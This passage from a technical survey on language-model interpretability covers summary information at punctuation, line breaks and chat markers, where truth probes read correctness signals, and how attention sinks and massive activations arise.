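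### Full stops in later models

More recent experiments have recovered much more than sentiment from punctuation. McCoy and colleagues studied seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. At each of five layers, they trained a small transformer to rebuild the preceding sentence from the activation at the full stop alone, and counted an answer as correct only if every word was right and in the right place. These transformers made no mistakes on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" at any layer of any model. They typically rebuilt over 85% of lists of three to five nouns and over 50% of longer sentences with varied grammar.

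The activation must therefore hold information about word order, because "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain" contain the same words. Further analysis suggested that it mainly encodes the words' positions in the sentence rather than their grammatical roles, so it is closer to a transcript than a summary. However, the task was easier than rebuilding arbitrary text because the sentences were simple and used only 80 nouns and 16 verbs. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the experiment also doesn't establish that the language model uses this information, because a newly trained decoder extracted it.

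Tokens other than sentence endings can also summarise earlier text. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families to reconstruct earlier text from a single token's activations, combined across all layers. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, while nouns gave some of the worst.

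They also deleted such tokens from benchmark questions. In four models, removing punctuation lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and by 3 to 5 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. These drops are weaker evidence for summary tokens than the reconstructions are, because text without punctuation is harder to parse and unlike most training data, so accuracy could fall even if the punctuation stored nothing.

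The main evidence against a general rule comes from *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on small logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set the activations of the full stops and the question mark to zero. If accuracy collapsed, the punctuation was necessary at that layer. They then zeroed everything except the punctuation, and if accuracy stayed high, the punctuation was sufficient.

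Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's. In three of Gemma's layers it was sufficient but not necessary, which implies that other tokens held the same information. The results from GPT-2's late layers provide little evidence about summaries of earlier sentences, because they depended on the question mark that ends the prompt, and the model may have been forming its answer at that token. Zeroing so many activations also puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

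Chauhan and colleagues also ran a gentler test. They replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different prompt, then asked a question about that other prompt. DeepSeek gave the other prompt's answer about 20% of the time when the swap was at most layers, but about 60% of the time when it was at layer 4. GPT-2's rate also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the first sentence stopped working around the same layer, as one would expect if the sentence's content moves to the full stop there. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

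Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the length of text a model can handle, or Gemma's training by distillation from a larger model, might explain the difference, but three models are too few to tell. Their result is compatible with the successful reconstructions from Gemma-3-27B, because a full stop can hold the content of a sentence even if the model mostly reads that content from elsewhere. A researcher can reasonably look for information at punctuation in a new model, but needs to intervene on that model to learn whether its answers depend on that information.

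Punctuation can also serve as an experimental control. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both sentences end with the same token, the full stop, so any difference between their activations at that token must come from earlier text. Without the full stop, the activations at the last token would differ partly because "star" and "planet" are different words.

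Leaving out the full stop raised the average AUROC at the embedding layer, before the model had computed anything, from 0.5 to 0.534. It also reduced the average advantage of a full linear probe over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016. The smaller gap made truth look almost one-dimensional, even though much of the measured signal was the identity of the last word.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to relying on the full stop because this assumes that the model carries the whole truth signal to the end of the sentence. Although using an identical full stop ensures that a signal found there isn't the identity of the last word, the objection matters most for negative results, because a signal missing from the full stop may still be present at an earlier token.

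### Line breaks

The line break after an option in a multiple-choice question can hold the model's assessment of whether that option is correct. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on school science questions with four options, each on its own line. They trained a probe at these line breaks to predict whether the preceding option was correct. The probe did poorly in early layers but well from the middle of the network onward. Without retraining, it also picked the right option every time on a simpler task, where the model only had to copy a colour named in the question. This held across layers 12 to 27 in Llama and 20 to 35 in Qwen.

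A second probe predicted which of the four options was correct, using tokens after the list. It succeeded in middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in late layers at the tokens of the phrase that asks for the answer. The researchers then shuffled the letters but left the options in place, so the first option might be labelled C. The probe still predicted the correct option's position in the list at the line break, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, it predicted the letter but no longer the position. These models seem to choose an option and then look up its letter.

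To test whether the line breaks affect the answer, Wong and colleagues used patching. Suppose that in one prompt A is "white", the right answer, and B is "grey", while in a second prompt the letters are swapped. The researchers copied activations at the line breaks from the first prompt into the second and measured how far the score $\ell$ for the first prompt's answer, A, recovered:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

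A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Content-aligned patching copies from the line break after "white" to the line break after "white", whose letter has changed. Symbol-aligned patching copies from the line break after option A to the one after option A, which is now "grey". In a second version, the letters stayed in order and the colours changed places. The researchers patched either the probe's single correctness direction or the whole activation:

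| Change between prompts | Alignment | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole activation | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters moved | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters moved | Symbol | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Contents moved | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Contents moved | Symbol | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The single direction works like a tick beside an option. Content alignment copies the tick from "white" to "white", which already has one, so it should change little. Symbol alignment puts the tick beside "grey", and the model shifts towards answering A, the letter that now labels "grey". The tick therefore influences which option the model chooses, and the model answers with that option's letter.

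Copying the whole activation from "white" to "white" brings back the answer A, so the activation also contains something tied to the letter. The low score of 0.18 appears only in Llama. Wong and colleagues suspect that the rest of the copied activation did not fit its new surroundings in that model.

The signal for the overall winner behaved differently. Patching it at the line break after the last option barely changed the answer, while patching it at the opening bracket just before the answer changed the answer completely. So a probe can read the winner at the line break, but the probe's directions there don't directly control the answer letter. According to the paper, a study that examines only the last token can miss that the model has already selected an option. These results come from two fairly small models and one prompt format.

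Line breaks can also hold information about text still to come, as when a model writing verse plans a rhyme at the end of the previous line. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for similar planning at the break between two paragraphs that Gemma-2-9B wrote on unrelated topics. They copied the activations of a single token into an otherwise empty prompt, let the model continue, and measured how similar the continuation was to the real second paragraph. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

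A study that stopped at the last word of the first paragraph would have found almost nothing about the second. The further rise after the break is less surprising, because by then the model has started writing the new paragraph. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same method recovered slightly less about the next paragraph than one could infer from that paragraph's first five tokens. In follow-up experiments, the break itself sometimes triggered planning of the next paragraph, but this was not a general rule.

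### Chat markers

Chat models receive each conversation inside a template, a set of fixed markers that separate the turns. These markers can work as summary tokens for the same reasons as full stops: they are identical across conversations, and those after the user's message can attend to all of it. One of these later markers opens the assistant's turn, and audits often read activations there. Researchers can easily discard template markers as formatting, or read one by accident because the last token of a chat prompt usually belongs to the template.

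Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the last token of a user's instruction and the last template token after it represent different concepts. Models refuse most harmful requests, so ordinary examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal. They therefore formed one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from accepted harmless ones, then checked where accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones fell.

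At the last token of the instruction, requests tended to group by whether they were harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model would refuse them. Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

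Suppose a user writes "Explain how to forge a prescription" and the model is about to comply. One researcher drops punctuation and template tokens as noise, so the last activation they read is the one at "prescription". It is close to the activations for harmful requests, so they conclude that the model represents the request as harmful. Another researcher reads only the last token of the prompt, which is a template token. Its activation is close to those for requests the model accepts, so they conclude that the model failed to recognise the harm. Both measurements are correct, but the second conclusion is wrong because the last template token mainly reflects whether the model will comply. Reading both tokens, which takes one more activation per layer, would have prevented the mistake.

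## Where in a question and answer a truth signal can be read

Researchers have read whether an answer is correct at several positions, usually calling what they find "truthfulness" wherever they find it. Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and it replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", followed by a few more words. A probe for correctness could go at any of these positions:

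| Position | Token in the example | What the activation can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question mark, or a chat marker after it | The question |
| First answer token | "The" | The question and one word of the reply |
| Token before the exact answer | "is" | The question and the opening of the reply |
| Exact answer tokens | "Hartford" | The above and the answer itself |
| Final token | The last token of the reply | Everything |

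The last column follows from causal masking, which prevents the activation at the last prompt token from depending on the answer that comes after it. If the model answers the same question twice, once with "Hartford" and once with "New Haven", the activation at that token is the same both times. A probe there gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to a single question is exactly 0.5. It can still do well across many questions, because some are easier for the model than others.

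### The peak at the exact answer

Interest in exact answer tokens comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which defines them as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever follows. The researchers had four models, versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. After removing refusals, they labelled each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes at every layer, on token positions from the last token of the question to the last token of the reply.

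The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote its opening words, and peaked at the exact answer. It rose again, less strongly, towards the end of the reply. Middle to later layers usually worked best, and nearly all the datasets and models showed this pattern. The researchers used separate data to choose the best layer for each position. Here are the AUROC values for the two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions, on Winobias, which tests common-sense reasoning about whom a pronoun refers to, and on maths problems.

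| Probed token | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, Winobias | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Final token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the final token to the exact answer raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.18, with an average of 0.11. The choice hardly mattered for Llama on trivia. For Mistral, a probe placed before the reply began did about as well as one at the end of it, so someone who studied only Mistral's final tokens could easily have concluded that the reply adds nothing. Probing the token right after the answer worked about as well as probing the answer itself, so the position didn't have to be exact to the token.

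Later work supports the finding that the signal is present before the answer begins. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on activations taken after the question but before the first word of the answer, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and they were better predictors than the confidence the models stated in words. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also finds a drop after the prompt, though its AUROC values are much lower. From just before the first output token to four positions later, AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.580 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.630 to 0.601 in Qwen2.5-7B. Simple confidence measures computed from the output did better than these probes, but they are available only once the model has started writing.

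The detector in *DRIFT* (2026) improved steadily as it received more of the answer, and its AUROC rose by 0.049 between the first 5% of the tokens and all of them. The improvement doesn't necessarily contradict this drop, because the detector uses every token so far, while Orgad and colleagues probed one token at a time. A detector that accumulates evidence can keep improving even where each token alone is less informative than the last prompt token.

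*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) objects that finding the exact answer in a reply requires the correct answer and often a second language model. This is partly overstated, because a second model can pick out the answer from the question and reply alone, whether or not the answer is right. The paper also finds that the final token is often noisy, because models drift off topic or repeat themselves, so it reads the last token of the first sentence instead. That is a sensible compromise for short factual answers, which tend to come early. A deceptive reply may have no short answer to pick out, so detectors of deception often have to pool over many tokens.

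A probe's accuracy may also come from where a token falls in the reply rather than from a truth signal. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests detectors of objects that a model mentions in an image caption but that are not in the image. Using the position of the object's first mention as the score worked about as well as several detectors based on the model's internals, and for some models it was the best or second-best method. The position of an exact answer in a reply also varies, so a probe there should have to beat a baseline that uses only position.

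### A signal from the question and a signal from the answer

A probe at "Hartford" could succeed because the activation reflects how well the answer fits the question, or because it reflects something about the reply alone, such as an unusual name or hesitant phrasing. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets.

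Their main experiment blocks attention to the question's key words, here "capital" and "Connecticut". For a probe at layer $k$, they set

$$\alpha_{ij}^{(l)} = 0 \quad \text{for all layers } l \le k,\ \text{key question tokens } j \text{ and later positions } i > j$$

so that no later token can take information directly from those words. They then ran the probe again. If its verdict changed, they called the example question-anchored, and if it stayed the same, answer-anchored. In some examples the probe's probability moved a great deal, and in others it hardly moved at any layer. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had much less effect.

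Sorting examples by whether a verdict flips will always produce two groups, even if there is only one mechanism and some verdicts are closer to the threshold. The evidence for two mechanisms therefore has to come from the other tests. Before sorting the examples, Luo and colleagues measured how strongly the probe's decision depended on attention from the question, and the values formed two clusters, one near zero.

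They also used a form of patching on questions that the model had answered correctly. Replacing "Connecticut" with "South Carolina", for example, makes "Hartford" wrong, so the probe's output should change if it depends on whether the answer fits the question. The output changed much more often for question-anchored examples than for the others. When they deleted the question and ran the model on the reply alone, the probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored examples and stayed about the same for the others.

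These results show convincingly that the probe relies on the question more in some cases than in others, but they are weaker evidence that the remaining signal comes from the answer itself. A reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is" repeats the question's key words, so the model can still check Hartford against Connecticut after losing access to the question. The same split appeared when the researchers probed the token before the exact answer, which in this example is the word "is". The model has not yet written "Hartford" at that point, so the probe cannot be reading a judgement of that word.

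The split tracks the model's knowledge. Question-anchored examples had higher accuracy and tended to concern better-known people, places and things, while answer-anchored ones more often concerned obscure facts. A second probe also predicted each example's group from the ordinary activations, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and four datasets.

Using the distinction improved detection. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, a single probe on Llama-3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.702. Two probes, each trained on one group and weighted by the second probe's estimate, reached 0.746, while two ordinary probes combined in the same way reached 0.712, so most of that gain came from specialisation. Adjusting how much the answer tokens attend to the question raised the AUROC to 0.791. The overall patterns were similar at all three positions that Luo and colleagues probed,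 so the choice of token does not by itself determine which of the two signals a probe reads.

### Confident labels before there is a claim

Many truth probes use statements instead of questions and read only the last token. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* objects that the truth signal may not last until that token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the statement is neither true nor false until "Latvia", and the paper argues that a probe should find a signal there and none before it.

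The paper tests a standard probe on every token. The probe is the difference between the average last-token activations of true and false statements at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B. It gave confident scores to words such as "the", "city" and "of", and to parts of a sentence that made no factual claim. In one text, it correctly labelled a false claim at the full stop (0.39, where 1 means true), but gave 0.95 to the question mark that ended the text.

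This may not count against reading the last token. The probe was not trained on tokens like "of", so there was no reason to expect a sensible score there. A signal before the claim is also not necessarily spurious. The results at the last prompt token suggest that at "The city of Riga is in", a model may already represent Latvia, or how confident it is about the country, although it cannot yet represent whether the finished statement will be true.

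The proposed remedy, called sAwMIL, learns which tokens to use. It treats each statement as a bag of token activations, and training has three stages:

1. A linear classifier learns to separate bags, assuming that a positive bag contains at least one informative token and a negative bag contains none.
2. The classifier scores every token in the positive bags. Only high-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia", keep a positive label.
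3. An ordinary linear classifier trains on the individual tokens with these new labels.

A combined classifier uses separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and abstains when the evidence doesn't clearly favour one label. The "neither" examples use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only to separate true from false often confidently classify such statements as one or the other.

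The paper tests 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. When the probes had to scan whole statements, sAwMIL beat a three-class probe trained on the last token in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. When both read only the last token, they performed about equally well, so the truth signal seems to be present at the last token in short statements like these. The stronger argument for sAwMIL is that the ends of claims aren't marked in ordinary text, and a last-token probe gives unreliable scores on other tokens. However, sAwMIL finds no signal before the claim partly because its second stage forbids positive labels there.

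### The text being judged and the verdict

Asking a model to judge a text adds another position to study, the token where it gives its verdict. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, compared activations there with activations at the text being judged. Their five yes-or-no tasks covered grammar, stereotypes, whether a text makes sense, everyday plausibility, and what follows from a short story. In one pair of texts, the first reads "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's parent", and the second replaces "parent" with "child". In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, they averaged the activations over the text's tokens and separately over the output tokens, then trained probes to predict the right verdict.

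The instruction was placed before the text, placed after it, or replaced with four worked examples. Probe accuracy at the text varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way, compared with 2.2 points at the output. Causal masking prevents an instruction placed after the text from affecting the text's activations, so the small variation suggests that the instruction adds little even when it comes first.

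Accuracy at the output also correlated with the models' actual performance (rank correlation 0.62), while accuracy at the text did not (−0.15). The gap was widest for everyday plausibility, where the correlations for individual examples were 0.70 at the output and 0.29 at the text. For the short stories, both correlations were weak, at 0.22 and 0.15.

Part of the close match at the output may be trivial. An activation at the word "yes" identifies that word, so a probe that detects the word will be right whenever the model is right. Consistent with this, the probe agreed most with the model's behaviour in early layers, where activations mostly encode token identity.

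Waldis and colleagues then blocked later tokens from attending to the instruction. When they blocked only the text tokens, the models' accuracy fell by 4.0 points and the probe's accuracy at the text fell by 0.8. When they blocked all later tokens, the models' accuracy fell by 58.0 points, from about 66% to about 8%, but the probe's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the text and 3.0 at the output. Guessing yes or no would give about 50%, so most of the fall in the models' accuracy must come from models no longer answering in the required form, a confound that the paper acknowledges. The changes in probe accuracy are a fairer measure, and they differ much less between the two interventions.

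A model may encode the right judgement at the tokens of a false statement and still write the wrong verdict. Someone who tests the model by reading only its output would then wrongly conclude that it lacks the information to recognise the statement as false. The study covers only one-word verdicts, so it does not show that the same mismatch occurs in longer replies.

### One concept or several

"Truthfulness" here covers at least two properties. The signal at the last prompt token concerns the question, while the signal at the exact answer can concern the particular answer. Because of causal masking, the signal at the last prompt token cannot depend on whether the model goes on to answer "Hartford" or "New Haven". Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probe's score also tracks when a model says "I don't know", which suggests that the property read at the last prompt token is close to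 confidence.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, offer a more exact account. Let $m(a)$ be the total probability of all the replies that give answer $a$. They propose that the last prompt token encodes how concentrated these probabilities are,

$$C = \sum_a m(a)^2$$

and that the final answer token encodes how probable that answer was compared with others. If a model would say "Hartford" 90% of the time and "New Haven" 10%, then $C = 0.82$, and at 50% each it would be 0.5. Swapping the two cities leaves $C$ unchanged, so it measures how settled the model is and says nothing about whether it is right.

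In four Qwen and Gemma models, a probe at the last prompt token correctly identified which of two new questions had the more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time. Yu and colleagues trained probes at the final answer token, using only pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer the model assigned the higher probability. On school science questions, these probes selected the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for a baseline that used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A probe can therefore appear to detect truth even if its training data contained no correct answers.

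They also trained probes with ordinary correctness labels, but only on questions where the model preferred a wrong answer. On new questions, these probes did worse than the baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while probes trained where the model preferred the correct answer did better in all 12. The reversal shows that such probes largely follow the model's own preference. That preference could still be something like a belief rather than a mere probability, because a model that believed the wrong answer would produce the same reversal.

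The truth signal at the exact answer probably reflects more than the answer's probability. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to choose one. In some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. A score that tracked only how often the model gave each answer would have favoured the common wrong answers.

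It is harder to settle whether the signal at the answer is a single concept. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on, AUROC was mostly above 0.5, but reversed predictions counted as successes, so it could not fall below 0.5. After they subtracted the performance obtainable from the model's output confidence alone, little remained except between tasks that require similar skills. sAwMIL transferred better. When it was trained on one of its three topics and tested on the others, its predictions had average correlations of 0.63 to 0.81 with the correct labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all three topics used short statements of similar form, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that transfer gets much worse when judging a statement takes even a few more steps.

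*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles these results by proposing that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. The general directions detect truth across domains, but the specific ones work better for changing what the model says. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far for finished claims. It doesn't establish that the same direction works at different positions, because most of these studies trained a new probe at each one. The steering test in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* hints that it might. Adding sAwMIL's "true" direction at "in", one token before the claim is complete, changed the probability of the correct continuation more than the probability of a random continuation, so a direction learned from finished claims had some effect before the claim was finished.

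## Attention sinks and very large activations in language models

Many language models give the first token of a prompt more attention than any other token, even though it usually holds almost no information about the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest attention weight in 98% of heads. A token that attracts this much attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. It usually also has massive activations, which are a few coordinates of its activation vector that can be thousands of times larger than a typical one. A researcher who averages over positions without accounting for this may mostly measure the first token.

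### Why attention collects on the first token

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the activation at each position. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ give a score $s_{ij}$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The head adds up the values using these weights, which are always positive and sum to one.

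Softmax can't give every token a weight of zero, which is a problem for a head that is needed only occasionally. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but nearly dormant on Wikipedia text. When there is no apostrophe, the first head should add nothing to the residual stream, but spreading its attention evenly over 100 tokens would add the average of 100 irrelevant values.

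A token whose value vector is close to zero solves the problem. If its score is about 9.2 higher than the score of each of 99 other tokens, it receives 99% of the attention weight and the head's output almost vanishes. The first token works well for this because every later position can attend to it and its activation hardly depends on the text, as explained below.

Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require a sink. In the simplest one, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the head put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at a position without the trigger, their values would have to be near zero to keep the output at zero, and the head would then have nothing to average at the trigger. As the error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, the weight on the first token must therefore approach one at every position without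 the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position. Attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax and does not force the weights to sum to one can solve the same task without a sink. The task is artificial, but the apostrophe head behaves in much the same way.

### How the activation becomes so large

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the process goes like this:

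1. Causal masking lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every prompt, and this map turns the activation towards a particular direction $s$.
2. The feed-forward block of layer 2 greatly amplifies whatever lies along $s$. If $h$ is the block's normalised input, its output in a few coordinates $k$ is roughly $\lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$, with a very large $\lambda_k$. These coordinates share the direction $s$, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.
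3. The residual stream carries the large values upwards. Later layers add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, until the feed-forward block of layer 31 adds values of the opposite sign and cancels the spike.
4. In between, each block first normalises its input to a fixed length, $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h \rVert$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The spike takes up nearly all of that length, so the block receives almost the same vector whatever the token was.
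5. A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key. Heads whose queries lie closer to this key than to other keys give the token a high score, and it becomes a sink.

Suppose the spike has length 1,000, the rest of the activation has length 10, and $d$ is 4,096. Normalisation scales the whole vector to length 64, which leaves a length of only 0.64 for everything that distinguishes this token from other spiking tokens.

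Sun and colleagues also placed each item in the vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens (99.65%) spiked, and the share was at least 98.4% in all seven models they tested. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that training had hardly changed. Deleting the special marker that starts many prompts therefore doesn't remove the spike, because the next token becomes first and spikes instead. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker, the first token's activation also pointed in almost the same direction for inputs from different tasks once the spike had appeared.

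The details of the amplification are less settled. The formula in step 2 assumes that a nonlinear function in the feed-forward block barely changes its input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this was approximately true in only one of six models. They trace the spike instead to a single coordinate of the block's input. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token, and no other coordinate there reached 2. Random input vectors produced massive activations when their largest number was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in either of two other coordinates. In their theory, the output also grows with the square of the input, so the two accounts agree on most of what matters to someone reading activations.

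GPT-2 produces a similar result through a different mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the model's sink depends on a constant added to every query and on the vector that encodes the first position, which the first layer's MLP amplifies. On average, later tokens gave the first position 56% of their attention. Replacing the first position's encoding with the second's reduced this to 2%, while erasing the first token's embedding left it at 56%. Many newer models have no such constant in their queries and still form sinks, so a correction that works for GPT-2 may not work for them.

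### Delimiters and other later sinks

Full stops and line breaks can spike too, even though they can attend to earlier text. According to Sun and colleagues, the learned scaling in the early layers makes these tokens' vectors unusually long, so several heads attend mainly from the delimiter to itself. The delimiter is then processed almost like a first token, which can attend only to itself. The same linear maps turn its vector towards $s$, and the feed-forward block amplifies it.

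This doesn't happen to every delimiter. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that boundary tokens such as line breaks received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens, but did not have unusual values in the massive-activation coordinates. The queries that attended to them also differed from those that attended to the first token. The size of a delimiter's largest coordinates therefore helps distinguish a sink from one of the summary tokens described earlier.

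Sinks can also appear well into a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) followed 75 tokens in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-14B that later became sinks. Before the MLP of layer 22, their activations had little similarity to the first token's activation, but the MLP's output was almost perfectly aligned with it. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) gives causal evidence that this direction matters. Rotating an ordinary token's activation towards the first token's created both a sink and massive activations, and rotating the activations of existing later sinks away from it removed both.

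### Whether sinks depend on massive activations

In a trained model, removing the massive activations can remove the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, deleted only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. Before the deletion, 85% to 100% of the heads in affected layers gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average; afterward, none did. The first token's activation, normally at least a hundred times longer than those of other tokens, was now at most twice as long.

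Training a model with a different design can separate attention sinks from very large activations. Qiu et al. (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1, to a model with 15 billion parameters. Without gates, the largest activation averaged 1,053 across layers and the first token received 46.7% of the attention. A gate on the values cut the largest activation to 125 but first-token attention only to 29.7%, so the model kept a strong sink with only moderately large activations. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* describes this gate as not reducing attention to the first token, although that attention fell by more than a third. A gate on each head's output cut the largest activation to 94 and first-token attention to 4.8%.

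Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and showed that attention sinks and very large activations can each occur without the other. Their sink ratio is the share of heads that give the first token a large part of their attention. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change to the model or its training | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
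|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Also restrict input normalisation to queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The bounded function gave the model more sinks but far smaller activations, and training only on later positions gave it fewer sinks but activations ten times larger, so neither requires the other. This is compatible with the result from Llama 3 8B, because that experiment disabled a mechanism the model had already learned, while these models could learn a different one during training. Researchers can reasonably expect to find both in an ordinary released model, but should measure both in a model with gates or unusual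 normalisation. The Qwen3-Next models already use the output gate, according to Qiu et al.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) also reports that sinks and large activations changed independently. The four models studied had only about a million parameters each, and gating did not reproduce its published effect in them, so the result adds little to the evidence from larger models.

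### Whether sinks are useful

Some researchers treat heads that attend mostly to a sink as redundant and remove them. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tested this by removing one head at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni and asking it whether certain objects or sounds were actually present in a video. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 improved the overall result by 1.36%, while removing one with a score of 0.78 worsened it by 3.91%. The sink score did not predict whether a head could be removed without harm. This isn't surprising if such heads are dormant on most inputs but important on a few.

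Yoo and colleagues then set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to it. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another, so models trained with sinks evidently rely on them. But Sun and colleagues studied a model trained with a gate on each coordinate of its attention output, where the gate was computed from the current activation. This model had a sink ratio of only 4.5% and a perplexity of 10.0, slightly better than the ordinary model's 10.1. Transformers seem to need some way to switch heads off, and ordinary softmax models learn to use a sink for this.

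Sinks may also help a model ignore distant text. Sun and colleagues observed that sink heads otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. This fits the last row of the table, where a model that never had to predict from a short context formed far fewer sinks.

### Whether the first token holds information about the prompt

Because of causal masking, the first token's activation can't contain information about the rest of the prompt. If the first token is a start marker, its activation is the same for every prompt.

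Yoo and colleagues call the sink's value a "global signal", meaning that nearly all positions receive it. The first token adds $\alpha_{i1} v_1$ to a head's output at position $i$, where $v_1$ is the first token's value. If most positions give the first token a similar weight, this term is nearly constant across them. Such a constant can affect how the model works, as the accuracy losses suggest, without containing anything about the video.

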